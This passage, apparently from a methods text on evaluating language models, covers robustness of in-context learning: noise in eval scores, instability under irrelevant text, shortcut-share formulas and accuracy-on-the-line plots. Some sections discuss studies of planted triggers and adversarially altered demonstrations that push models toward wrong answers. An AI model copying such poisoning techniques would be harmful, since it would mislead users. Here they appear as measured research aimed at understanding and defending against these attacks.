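Another source of error is the randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the error due to the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces only the error from randomness. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with asking once, and any number of repeats can remove at most two thirds of it.

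A test score also depends on the choice of demonstrations. All 400 answers may rely on the same few examples, and another set might have given a very different score. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022), prompts drawn at random from 20 training examples had an average accuracy of 74.6% on one task, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and the worst scored 50.3%. Testing one such prompt on more questions would measure its accuracy more precisely but reveal little about the others. The average accuracy of ten independently drawn prompts would have a standard error of about 3.6 points.

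The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy, so testers should shuffle them and average over several orders. It also helps to make each misleading prompt from a clean one by changing only the labels or the cue, because differences between sets of demonstrations then largely cancel out when testers calculate the drop in accuracy.

### Steady averages and changing answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how much individual answers change when a prompt contains irrelevant text. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before each question. The questions, up to 500 per benchmark, came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which cover academic subjects, and SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual knowledge. Eight models answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with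 it, using each of ten random texts twice.

This gives an accuracy for each question in each condition. With Δ for the accuracy with the extra text minus the accuracy without it, the measures are:

> average change = mean of Δ over all questions
>
> instability = mean of |Δ| over all questions
>
> worst-tail degradation = average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, the average change is zero and the instability is 40 points.

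Both instability and worst-tail degradation would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because two batches of 20 answers rarely contain the same number of correct ones. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew mock "with text" and "without text" batches from the answers given without text. They computed both measures on each pair of batches and subtracted the averages from the real results. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, noise made up 2.1 of the 6.7 points of raw instability, which left 4.6. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GPQA-Diamond, it made up 5.5 of the 8.5 points, which left 3.0.

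The adjusted results on MMLU-Pro were as follows, with models answering without extended reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed:

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
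| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but the model lost about 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, and the tenth with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 11 and 9 correctly without the made-up words but answered 19 with them.

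The averages sometimes changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. Low instability can also result from low accuracy. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its accuracy there was 3.8%, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Using the same answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and to measure the loss on them exaggerates the loss, because some questions fall in that tenth through bad luck. As a second check, Zhang and colleagues chose the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this gave a loss of 29.0 points, slightly more than the 26.2 from subtraction. Subtraction probably removes too much, because noise adds little to the measured loss on questions where the text has a large effect.

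The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, while the correlation between two halves of one model's data averaged 0.73, so noise can't explain the difference between models. Changes tended to be larger on questions where a model's answer was uncertain to begin with, but their direction wasn't predictable.

Even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability, and longer texts generally caused more. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning removed much of the problem, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. Later training sometimes made the problem worse. Among smaller models tested on MMLU, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B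 had a worst-tail degradation of 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

The same scoring method works for misleading demonstrations. A tester can ask each question repeatedly, calculate the change for each one and subtract the noise. The average can probably hide large changes here too. Zhang and colleagues found the most instability when they replaced the made-up words with 20 earlier questions and the model's answers to them, which is close to a prompt with demonstrations.

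Changed answers need a different interpretation when the demonstrations are misleading. Made-up words favour no particular answer, so a changed answer shows that the model is unstable but not that it used a shortcut. Misleading demonstrations push towards a specific wrong answer, so their effects should add up across questions instead of cancelling out. Instability also counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, whereas testing for a shortcut requires recording which answer the model switched to. Irrelevant text is most useful here as a control. If neutral demonstrations of the same length change 5% of answers and misleading ones change 15%, only the 10-point difference needs to be explained by what the demonstrations teach.

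### A test in which the answer should change

Most of these measures count a changed answer against the model. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, introduced, does the opposite. It applies to tasks with two-part inputs, such as natural language inference, where a model may be able to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The tester replaces the first sentence with one from a random other item:

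| | First sentence | Second sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The other men shuffled. | The other men were shuffled around. | depends on the item |
| After the swap | The dog barked. | The other men were shuffled around. | neutral |

"Neutral" means that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The test uses only items on which the model's original answer was something else, so a model that reads both sentences should change its answer:

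> attentiveness = changed answers after the swap / items whose original answer was not neutral

Each item is its own baseline, and the tester doesn't have to know which words in the second sentence act as the cue. Elazar and colleagues tried five replacements per item. They also checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand. The correct answer changed in all 50 MNLI pairs but in only 70% of the SNLI pairs, so they dropped SNLI. Its sentences describe photographs, and two random ones often seem to be about the same person.

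On MNLI, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 became more accurate and less attentive as the number of demonstrations grew:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

One explanation is that the demonstrations encouraged the model to answer from the second sentence. Another is that balanced demonstrations made GPT-3 less inclined to answer "neutral". A model that readily gives that answer will often pass the test, whether or not it uses the first sentence. When Elazar and colleagues made half of the demonstrations neutral, attentiveness was a few points higher, which fits the second explanation but leaves most of the fall unexplained. They also suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI items during training, which would help with the original pairs but not with the swapped ones.

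Adding swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to the demonstrations raised attentiveness to 76.7% but cut accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. A tester who looked only at attentiveness would have called this an improvement.

A high score doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Two random sentences usually share few words, so a model that relies on word overlap will pass by changing its answer after the swap, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. The same model would fail on the conflict items in HANS.

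## Drawing and reading the plot

The plot shows accuracy on clean inputs on the horizontal axis and accuracy on misleading inputs on the vertical axis. Each point is one model with one kind of prompt. Plotting both accuracies distinguishes models that have the same drop in accuracy. On a two-label task, for example, one model might fall from 95% to 75% and another from 60% to 40%. Both lose 20 points, but only the second falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

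In the simplest version, clean accuracy is accuracy on aligned items and misleading accuracy is accuracy on conflict items, with the same demonstrations for both. Vertical and horizontal lines at chance level make the plot easier to read, as does the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. It also helps to plot the model's two accuracies without demonstrations as a separate point, because a model that is unaffected by its demonstrations will stay close to that point.

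With two labels and equal numbers of items for each, some simple strategies have fixed positions:

| What the model does | Clean accuracy | Misleading accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 100% | 100% | top right corner |
| Always follows the shortcut | 100% | 0% | bottom right corner |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | centre |
| Gives the same label every time | 50% | 50% | centre |
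| Takes the cue to mean the opposite label | 0% | 100% | top left corner |

Real models fall in between, and most positions have more than one explanation. A model near the top right corner may have learned the rule from the demonstrations, or it may already have been able to do the task. Chance accuracy without demonstrations would rule out the second explanation. A point halfway up the diagonal could be a model that sometimes uses the rule and otherwise guesses, or a weak model that doesn't use its demonstrations. Points slightly above the diagonal usually come from sampling error or conflict items that happen to be easier.

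The bottom right corner means something different when the tester misleads the model with wrong labels. Clean accuracy is then accuracy after correctly labeled demonstrations, and a model in that corner has learned the labels in its prompt, whether they are right or wrong.

### From two accuracies to three shares

A simple model turns a point on the plot into an estimate of how often a language model uses the shortcut. Suppose that a share r of its answers follows the rule, a share s follows the shortcut, and the rest are guesses that are right half the time. The rule is right on every item, the shortcut only on aligned ones. If A is the accuracy on aligned items and M the accuracy on conflict items, then:

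> A = r + s + (1 − r − s)/2
>
> M = r + (1 − r − s)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s. Adding them gives 1 + r. So:

> s = A − M
>
> r = A + M − 1

For a model with A = 0.95 and M = 0.65, the formulas give s = 0.30 and r = 0.60, so the remaining 10% of its answers are guesses. A second model with A = M = 0.65 has s = 0 and r = 0.30, so 70% of its answers are guesses. The first model uses the rule twice as often as the second, even though both have the same accuracy on misleading inputs and the second looks perfectly robust because its accuracy doesn't drop on them.

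With 400 items of each kind, sampling error alone puts a margin of about 5 points either way on the first model's r and s. The formulas also depend on several assumptions:

- The shares are the same on aligned and conflict items, so neither set is harder.
- Each answer comes from the rule, the shortcut or a guess, and never from a combination.
- An answer that follows the rule is always right, and one that follows the shortcut always matches the cue.
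- Guesses are even, or the labels are balanced in both sets so that a preference for one label cancels out.

Since no share can be negative, every point that fits these assumptions lies in a triangle whose corners are pure rule use, pure shortcut use and pure guessing. If a point lies well outside the triangle, at least one assumption is false, but the assumptions can also be false when the point lies inside it.

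With more than two labels, the shortcut rate provides a third measurement. Call it S, and let K be the number of labels. A guess now has a 1/K chance of matching any given label:

> A = r + s + (1 − r − s)/K
>
> M = r + (1 − r − s)/K
>
> S = s + (1 − r − s)/K

The guesses cancel again, so s = A − M as before and r = A − S. If a four-label test gives A = 0.85, M = 0.55 and S = 0.35, then s = 0.30, r = 0.50, and guesses make up the remaining 0.20. Half of those guesses should land on the two labels that neither the rule nor the shortcut favours, so we can check the result by seeing whether 10% of answers on conflict items match neither. They do here, since M and S add up to 0.90. A remainder of 0.02 or 0.25 would mean that the model did not guess evenly or that it behaved differently on the two sets of items.

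### When "clean" means cue-free

The formulas fail when the clean accuracy comes from cue-free items, where the shortcut can't help and accuracy is usually lower than A.

Tang and colleagues report this kind of clean accuracy in their test of planted triggers. GPT2-large scored 63.32% on ordinary SST-2 reviews and 12.20% on misleading ones with a single-word trigger. With these figures, the formula for r gives 0.6332 + 0.1220 − 1 = −0.245, which is impossible because r is the share of items on which the model follows the rule.

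Misleading accuracy alone gives a better estimate of the shortcut share, s. Rearranging the equation for M gives s = 1 − 2M + r. Because r can't be below zero, s must be at least 1 − 2 × 0.122 = 0.756. Every answer that follows the rule is right, so r can't be above 0.122 and s is at most 0.878. The shortcut share is therefore between 76% and 88%, well above the 51-point drop in accuracy. The drop understates the share because accuracy on clean inputs was only 63%.

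All the misleading reviews had the same correct label, so this estimate also counts any preference for the other label as shortcut use. With the trigger in its demonstrations, GPT2-large scored 65.85% on ordinary reviews. If these were split evenly between the two classes, it scored at least 31.7% on the class used for the misleading set. A preference for one label could therefore explain a fall to 31.7%, but the trigger in the query must have caused the rest of the fall, which was at least 19.5 points.

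The cue-free score also suggests that the model used the rule on a smaller share of the misleading items. If it guessed evenly whenever it didn't use the rule, a score of 63.32% on a balanced set means that it used the rule on about 27% of items. On the misleading items, it can't have used the rule on more than 12.2%. The trigger seems to have displaced the rule on some reviews that the model would otherwise have judged by content.

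### Models that weigh both features

A model might also consider the rule and the cue together on every item. Suppose that each item gives the model some evidence for the rule's answer, and that its strength varies between items along a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. The cue adds a fixed amount c when it agrees with the rule and subtracts c when it disagrees. The model answers correctly if the total is above zero. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

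> A = Φ(m + c)
>
> M = Φ(m − c)

The earlier example of 95% and 65% fits this account exactly, with m = 1.02 and c = 0.63. Under this account, the cue has some influence on every answer, so there is no separate 30% that comes from the shortcut. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which account is right.

The choice matters when a tester compares models. The following three models give the cue the same weight, c = 0.63, and differ only in how well they can do the task:

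| Strength of the rule evidence (m) | Clean accuracy | Misleading accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 26.4% | 47 points |
| 1.02 | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 3 points |

The formula s = A − M would give shortcut shares of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.03. The last value is small because the third model is good enough at the task that the cue rarely changes the outcome, not because the model has almost stopped using the cue. The drop A − M still measures the cue's net effect on accuracy, which may be all that a user cares about, but it is a poor measure of the weight that the model gives to the cue.

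Cue-free items might separate the two accounts, but not easily, because their predictions overlap. For the middle model, the weighing account predicts 84% accuracy on these items. The account with separate shares predicts 80% if the model guesses where it would have used the cue, and up to 95% if it uses the rule there instead.

### Forced and found trade-offs

A plot can show a trade-off that comes only from arithmetic. In Si and colleagues' two-label tests, for example, the accuracies on the two features always sum to one. A plot of accuracy on sentiment against accuracy on topic would therefore put every model on the same downward-sloping line, even one that answered at random. The line would not be evidence that learning one feature makes a model worse at the other.

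A third possible answer only loosens the constraint. In FakeContext-Bench, the established rule's answer and the false rule's answer together make up about 90% to 95% of each model's answers. If we plotted one share against the other, the points would therefore fall close to a line however each model split its answers between the two.

No such constraint links aligned items to conflict items, because a model that always follows the rule gets 100% on both. A trade-off between them is something that an experiment has to find. The model of three shares shows how one can arise when a developer changes the model with A = 0.95 and M = 0.65:

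| Change | New clean accuracy | New misleading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut answers become rule answers | 95% | 95% |
| Shortcut answers become guesses | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses become rule answers | 100% | 70% |

In the second row, the developer has removed the shortcut without replacing it. Accuracy rises by 15 points on misleading inputs and falls by 15 points on clean ones. Anyone whose inputs still contain a helpful cue gets less accurate results, but the first row shows that a better method could avoid this loss.

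Training on a wider spread of tasks can also create a trade-off. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), it helps a model with tasks far from the typical one but makes it worse on tasks like those in training. The argument for the benefit uses an upper limit on the error, which grows more slowly for unusual tasks when training covered more of them. Real errors could be well below that limit.

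### Pareto frontiers

When no model is best on both axes, a tester can still rule some out. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Misleading accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 60% | yes |
| Q | 90% | 75% | yes |
| R | 85% | 70% | no, Q is better on both |
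| T | 80% | 80% | yes |

The choice between P, Q and T depends on how often misleading inputs occur in use and how much harm a wrong answer does. If misleading inputs are rare, P is the best of the three.

Which models are on the frontier also depends on the sample of questions. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of shortening a model's reasoning. They plotted measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests against the length of its reasoning. They then drew 10,000 new samples from their test questions, with repeats allowed, and worked out the frontier for each. On a safety test with 400 harmful requests, the frontier had exactly the same members as the original in only 30.8% of the samples. The original members appeared in most samples, but others near the boundary sometimes joined them. Two of the methods had refusal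 rates of 65.3% and 65.0%, a difference of one request.

A frontier also tends to look slightly too good, like the best score among many prompts, because models whose scores were raised by chance are more likely to be on it. It covers only models that someone has tried, so an empty top right corner is weak evidence that no model can reach it.

### Effective robustness

Researchers studying image classifiers have long used a similar plot, with accuracy on an ordinary test set on the horizontal axis and accuracy on a changed one, such as photographs from another source, on the vertical axis. Some of the ideas from that work apply to in-context learning, but the results don't transfer directly, because those classifiers learned from thousands or millions of images rather than from a prompt.

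One is a correction for general ability. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a classifier that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the changed test, but it was also much more accurate to start with. To allow for this, they fitted a line to 78 standard models and asked how far any other model was above it:

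> effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary test

For prompts, suppose that all ordinary models gave the cue a weight of 0.63. Under the weighing account, those with 95% clean accuracy would have 65% misleading accuracy, and those with 90% clean accuracy would have 51%. A new model with 90% clean accuracy and 65% misleading accuracy would then have an effective robustness of 14 points, although its misleading accuracy would only equal that of an ordinary model with 95% clean accuracy.

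An effective robustness of zero means only that a model's accuracy on misleading inputs is typical for its accuracy on clean ones. If every model used to fit the line relies on the shortcut, a model can rely on it just as heavily and still score zero. Fitting the line also takes many comparable models, so a test of three or four language models isn't enough.

A model can also have a positive score and still be worse than the standard one. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames. But the ResNet50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the standard ResNet50. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary images that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the difference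 in accuracy from the standard model, which they call relative robustness.

The way testers select items can bend the line. One of the tests, ImageNet-A, contains only images that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among better ones. A tester who keeps only the misleading prompts that fool a particular language model should expect a similar bend at that model's accuracy.

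### When the points form a straight line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. On many pairs of tests, the points fell almost exactly on one rising line. Changing a classifier's design, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. For 1,060 classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.5% of the variation.

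The line is straight only on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a bell curve with that share of the area below it. This stretches the ends of the axis, so the step from 95% to 97.7% is as long as the one from 50% to 64%. Models that give the cue equal weight also form a straight line on this scale, parallel to the diagonal and 2c below it.

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with an idealised case. Items with each label form a round cloud of points, and a classifier separates the two clouds with a flat boundary. In the changed test, the clouds are closer together by a factor α and wider by a factor γ, and their centres have also moved in a random direction. When items have very many features, a random direction has almost no effect on any particular classifier, which leaves:

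> Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the changed test) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the ordinary test)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scores 95% on the ordinary test would score about 88% on the changed one, and a classifier that scores 80% would score about 72%.

However, the direction has to be independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses it with knowledge of them, the points can be far from any line. A tester who writes conflict items chooses it this way, because the items are meant to oppose a cue that models probably use. There is therefore little reason to expect a language model with higher clean accuracy to also do better on these items.

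The line also failed for some image tests. In Camelyon17, classifiers judge whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the changed test uses samples from a hospital that was absent from training. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the changed one.

### When the line falls

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found that better ordinary accuracy sometimes went with worse accuracy on the new hospital. They retrained only the last layer of ten existing networks, using different random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. The results from these sets covered a much wider area of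 the plot and made the downward pattern obvious. The pattern also appeared, to different extents, in four of five further datasets.

Earlier studies could have missed such a pattern because of which models they included. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained normally for ten passes, and put all ten networks on one plot, the plot showed a vertical band instead of falling lines. Choosing the version of each model with the best clean accuracy also hides the pattern, because it discards versions that are more robust but less accurate on clean inputs. Testers who pick the prompt with the highest clean accuracy could miss the pattern for the same reason.

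Teney and colleagues interpret the possible patterns as follows:

| Pattern across models | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The changed test differs only mildly |
| Vertical line | Training doesn't determine which of several features the models use |
| Flat line at low accuracy | The change is so severe that nothing learned carries over |
| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but on a task where ordinary accuracy also varies |
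| Falling line | Training rewards a feature that misleads on the changed test |

They also prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can reduce the error on ordinary data and increase it on changed data. Other researchers have reached higher accuracy on Camelyon17 than they did, both on ordinary data and on the new hospital, using methods that bring in extra knowledge about the task.

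Later work suggests that rising lines are weak evidence about shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of items within standard test sets, sometimes more than half of a set, on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The overall average had hidden these groups. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how the researchers used thousands of models to look for items that the best ones got wrong, setting aside items that were simply hard. A search over so many possible groups could still find some falling lines by chance, so a group is convincing only if the pattern also holds for models not used to choose it.

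*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a changed test can reveal reliance on a misleading feature, and shows that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading tests it audits still produce the line, which suggests that they can't reveal this reliance. Conflict items can, for the cue they reverse.

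Wrong training labels can make the line slope down instead of up. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), classifiers learned to read handwritten digits whose colour was a partly reliable cue. Accuracy on ordinary and changed inputs rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell, unless training stopped before the classifiers had fitted the wrong labels.

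### Attacked in-context learning

A few studies have measured the trade-off for in-context learning itself, using small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that work with numbers instead of text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on linear regression. Each demonstration pairs a list of 20 numbers with their weighted sum. The weights are the same throughout a prompt, and the transformer has to predict the sum for a new list. An attacker then alters some demonstrations to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong value.

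Since the answers are numbers, Anwar and colleagues measure errors:

> ground-truth error = average of (prediction − true value)²
>
> targeted error = average of (prediction − attacker's value)²

Ground-truth error and targeted error play the same roles as misleading accuracy and the shortcut rate, except that a successful attack makes the targeted error small. Attacks designed for a very simple transformer gave larger transformers a high ground-truth error, but their targeted error was also high. The attacks had therefore made the larger models' predictions wrong without bringing them close to the attacker's target.

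Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers on attacked prompts and plotted their error on clean prompts against their error under attack, so the best models are at the bottom left, where both errors are low. Training against altered results made the transformers more robust but moderately reduced their clean accuracy, whereas training against altered input lists reduced clean accuracy very little. These results come from a much simpler task than those in most prompts.

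Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, left the demonstrations correct and let the attacker alter the query by a limited amount. For a family of two-label tasks, Kumano proves that a trade-off can remain even with unlimited training tasks and demonstrations. The best classifier gives each feature this weight, when the features vary independently:

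> weight = average size of the feature / (its variance + τ)

Here τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the changes that the attacker can make. Suppose one feature has an average size of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average size of 0.2 and a variance of only 0.02. The second is small but more reliable, and without an attacker it gets ten times the weight of the first. A small change to the query can reverse it, however. If the attacker can move the query by 0.54, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.20. The accuracies work out as follows:

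| Weights chosen for | Accuracy on clean queries | Accuracy on attacked queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Attacked queries | 85.9% | 69.2% |

Each row is the best possible for its purpose, so more data would not help. The trade-off comes from the small feature, which is worth using only when nobody tampers with it.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on two-label image tasks and tested them on kinds of object not in their training data. On Tiny ImageNet, training with attacked queries raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. Chance variation across five training runs could produce a drop that small, so training with attacked queries may have barely reduced clean accuracy on Caltech-256.

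## Comparing model sizes and training methods

Tang and colleagues concluded from tests with planted triggers that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. If true, it would be worrying, because developers usually expect a larger model to be better.

### Do larger models use shortcuts more?

The single-word trigger lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by an average of 33.7 points across three sets of reviews, but lowered GPT2-base's by only 1.0. GPT2-base's small drop is a floor effect rather than a sign of robustness, because its accuracy on the ordinary reviews was only 50.21%, 50.82% and 52.38%, and guessing would give 50%. On SST-2 it lost 0.21 points, which was all it had above chance.

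The four OPT models are a fairer test, since all of them could do the tasks. Averaging Tang and colleagues' figures over their four datasets gives these results, with clean accuracy measured on cue-free items:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence | Misleading accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 51.9% |
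| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 57.1% |

With the sentence trigger, the drop in accuracy from clean to misleading inputs hardly depends on model size. OPT-13B lost slightly more than the other OPT models, but it was more accurate on clean inputs and still got more misleading items right than the two smallest models. On the product reviews in CR, it lost the least of the four. With the word trigger, OPT-13B lost twice as much as any other OPT model, but the loss did not rise steadily with size among the three smaller ones. GPT2-large, which is smaller than all four, lost more than any of them on both sets of film reviews.

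The claim looks somewhat better after a correction for ability. If models weigh the rule and the cue together on every item, equal drops suggest that the more accurate model gives the cue more weight. When clean accuracy comes from cue-free items, the weight is:

> c = Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(misleading accuracy)

For the sentence trigger, c averages 0.92, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.17 from the smallest OPT model to the largest. OPT-13B may well have relied on the cue more than the others did, but one model that differs from three similar ones is weak evidence of a trend with size. A stronger preference for the target label would also raise c.

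Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 base models, again with a difference that appears only at the top. They compared each model's score on ICLEval, where the demonstrated rules are valid, with its Reality Rate on FakeContext-Bench, where the demonstrations follow a false rule:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLEval | 44.85% | 67.21% | 69.66% | 72.25% |
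| Reality Rate | 27.58% | 27.66% | 27.51% | 24.12% |

The Reality Rate is practically the same for the 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and almost the whole fall comes in the last step, although they describe this as an overall inverse-scaling trend, meaning that larger models do worse. If every question were independent, that 3.4-point fall would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points. But the benchmark asks five questions about each false theory, and if a model treated all five alike, the margin would be about 5 points. It is safer to conclude that a 27-point gain in general in-context learning brought no extra resistance to false rules.

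Both studies compare models only up to 13 or 14 billion parameters, and trends like these can reverse at larger sizes. On the Hindsight Neglect task, for example, accuracy fell as model size increased, then recovered in the largest models.

### Why a larger model might notice more

Theory gives a reason to expect model size to have some effect. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) analysed two simplified kinds of transformer in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* and found that larger models use more features of the input.

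In one of their settings, each demonstration pairs a list of numbers with a weighted sum of them, and the transformer has a single layer. They measure its size by its rank, r, which limits how many independent features of the input it can use. Call the variance of feature i λᵢ, and let N be the number of demonstrations in each training prompt. The best possible model of rank r then scales the features like this:

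> scaling of feature i = N / ((N + 1) × λᵢ + total variance of all features), for the r features that vary most
>
> scaling of feature i = 0, for all the others

A small model therefore uses the most variable features in exactly the same way as a large one and does not use the rest.

This makes a difference when the demonstrations contain errors. Suppose that the answers in M demonstrations include random noise with variance σ². It follows from the solution above that the noise increases the average squared error by:

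> (σ² / M) × the sum of (scaling of feature i × λᵢ)² over the features the model uses

Every feature the model uses adds a term to the sum. If the training prompts were long, each term is close to 1, so with 20 demonstrations the noise adds about 0.1σ² for a model that uses two features and 0.5σ² for one that uses ten. On prompts like those in training, the larger model is still at least as good as the smaller one, because it could have learned to ignore the extra features.

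In the other setting, a classification task, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features are present. Shi and colleagues measure model size here by the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out information from elsewhere in the prompt. The best model with few heads focuses on the important features, and adding many more heads leads it to cover minor ones too. Their experiments with Llama models on five language tasks agreed with the theory.

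The theory is about noise, though, and a planted cue isn't noise. A small model keeps the features that vary most, whether or not they are the ones the tester had in mind. If these include a conspicuous cue, small models would follow it as readily as large ones, and only a subtle cue would affect large models more. The OPT results fit this explanation, since the planted sentence hurt all four models about equally and the planted word mainly hurt the largest. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four models and the explanation was devised after the results were known.

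### Does ability predict robustness?

Size is only a rough stand-in for ability, and two studies from 2026 that measured ability directly seem to contradict each other.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task once they master it. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, which differed in wording, demonstrations, sampling temperature or stray characters but had the same right answer. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Across the combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were robust on 81% to 94% of the questions.

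*When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, published in October 2026, found almost no linear relationship between an agent's accuracy with normal charts and its retention, the share of those successes that it repeated with misleading charts. The correlation across 13 agents was −0.07. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed 83.6% of the tasks with normal charts, but with misleading charts GPT-5.5 completed 36.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51.4%.

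The two studies are compatible, because their tests differ in at least three ways.

- What changes: a reworded question gives a model no reason to change its answer, whereas a misleading chart favours a particular wrong one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say themselves that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks or to changes in meaning.
- What counts as robust: they reward consistency, even when the answer is wrong. A model that followed the same shortcut in all 24 versions would get full marks. Retention counts only right answers.
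- What varies: their points cover six datasets of very different difficulty, while the chart study compares agents on one set of tasks. Models can be steadier on easy tasks than on hard ones without the best model on a given task being the steadiest.

Models that perform equally well can differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions consistently and gpt-oss-20b answered 56%.

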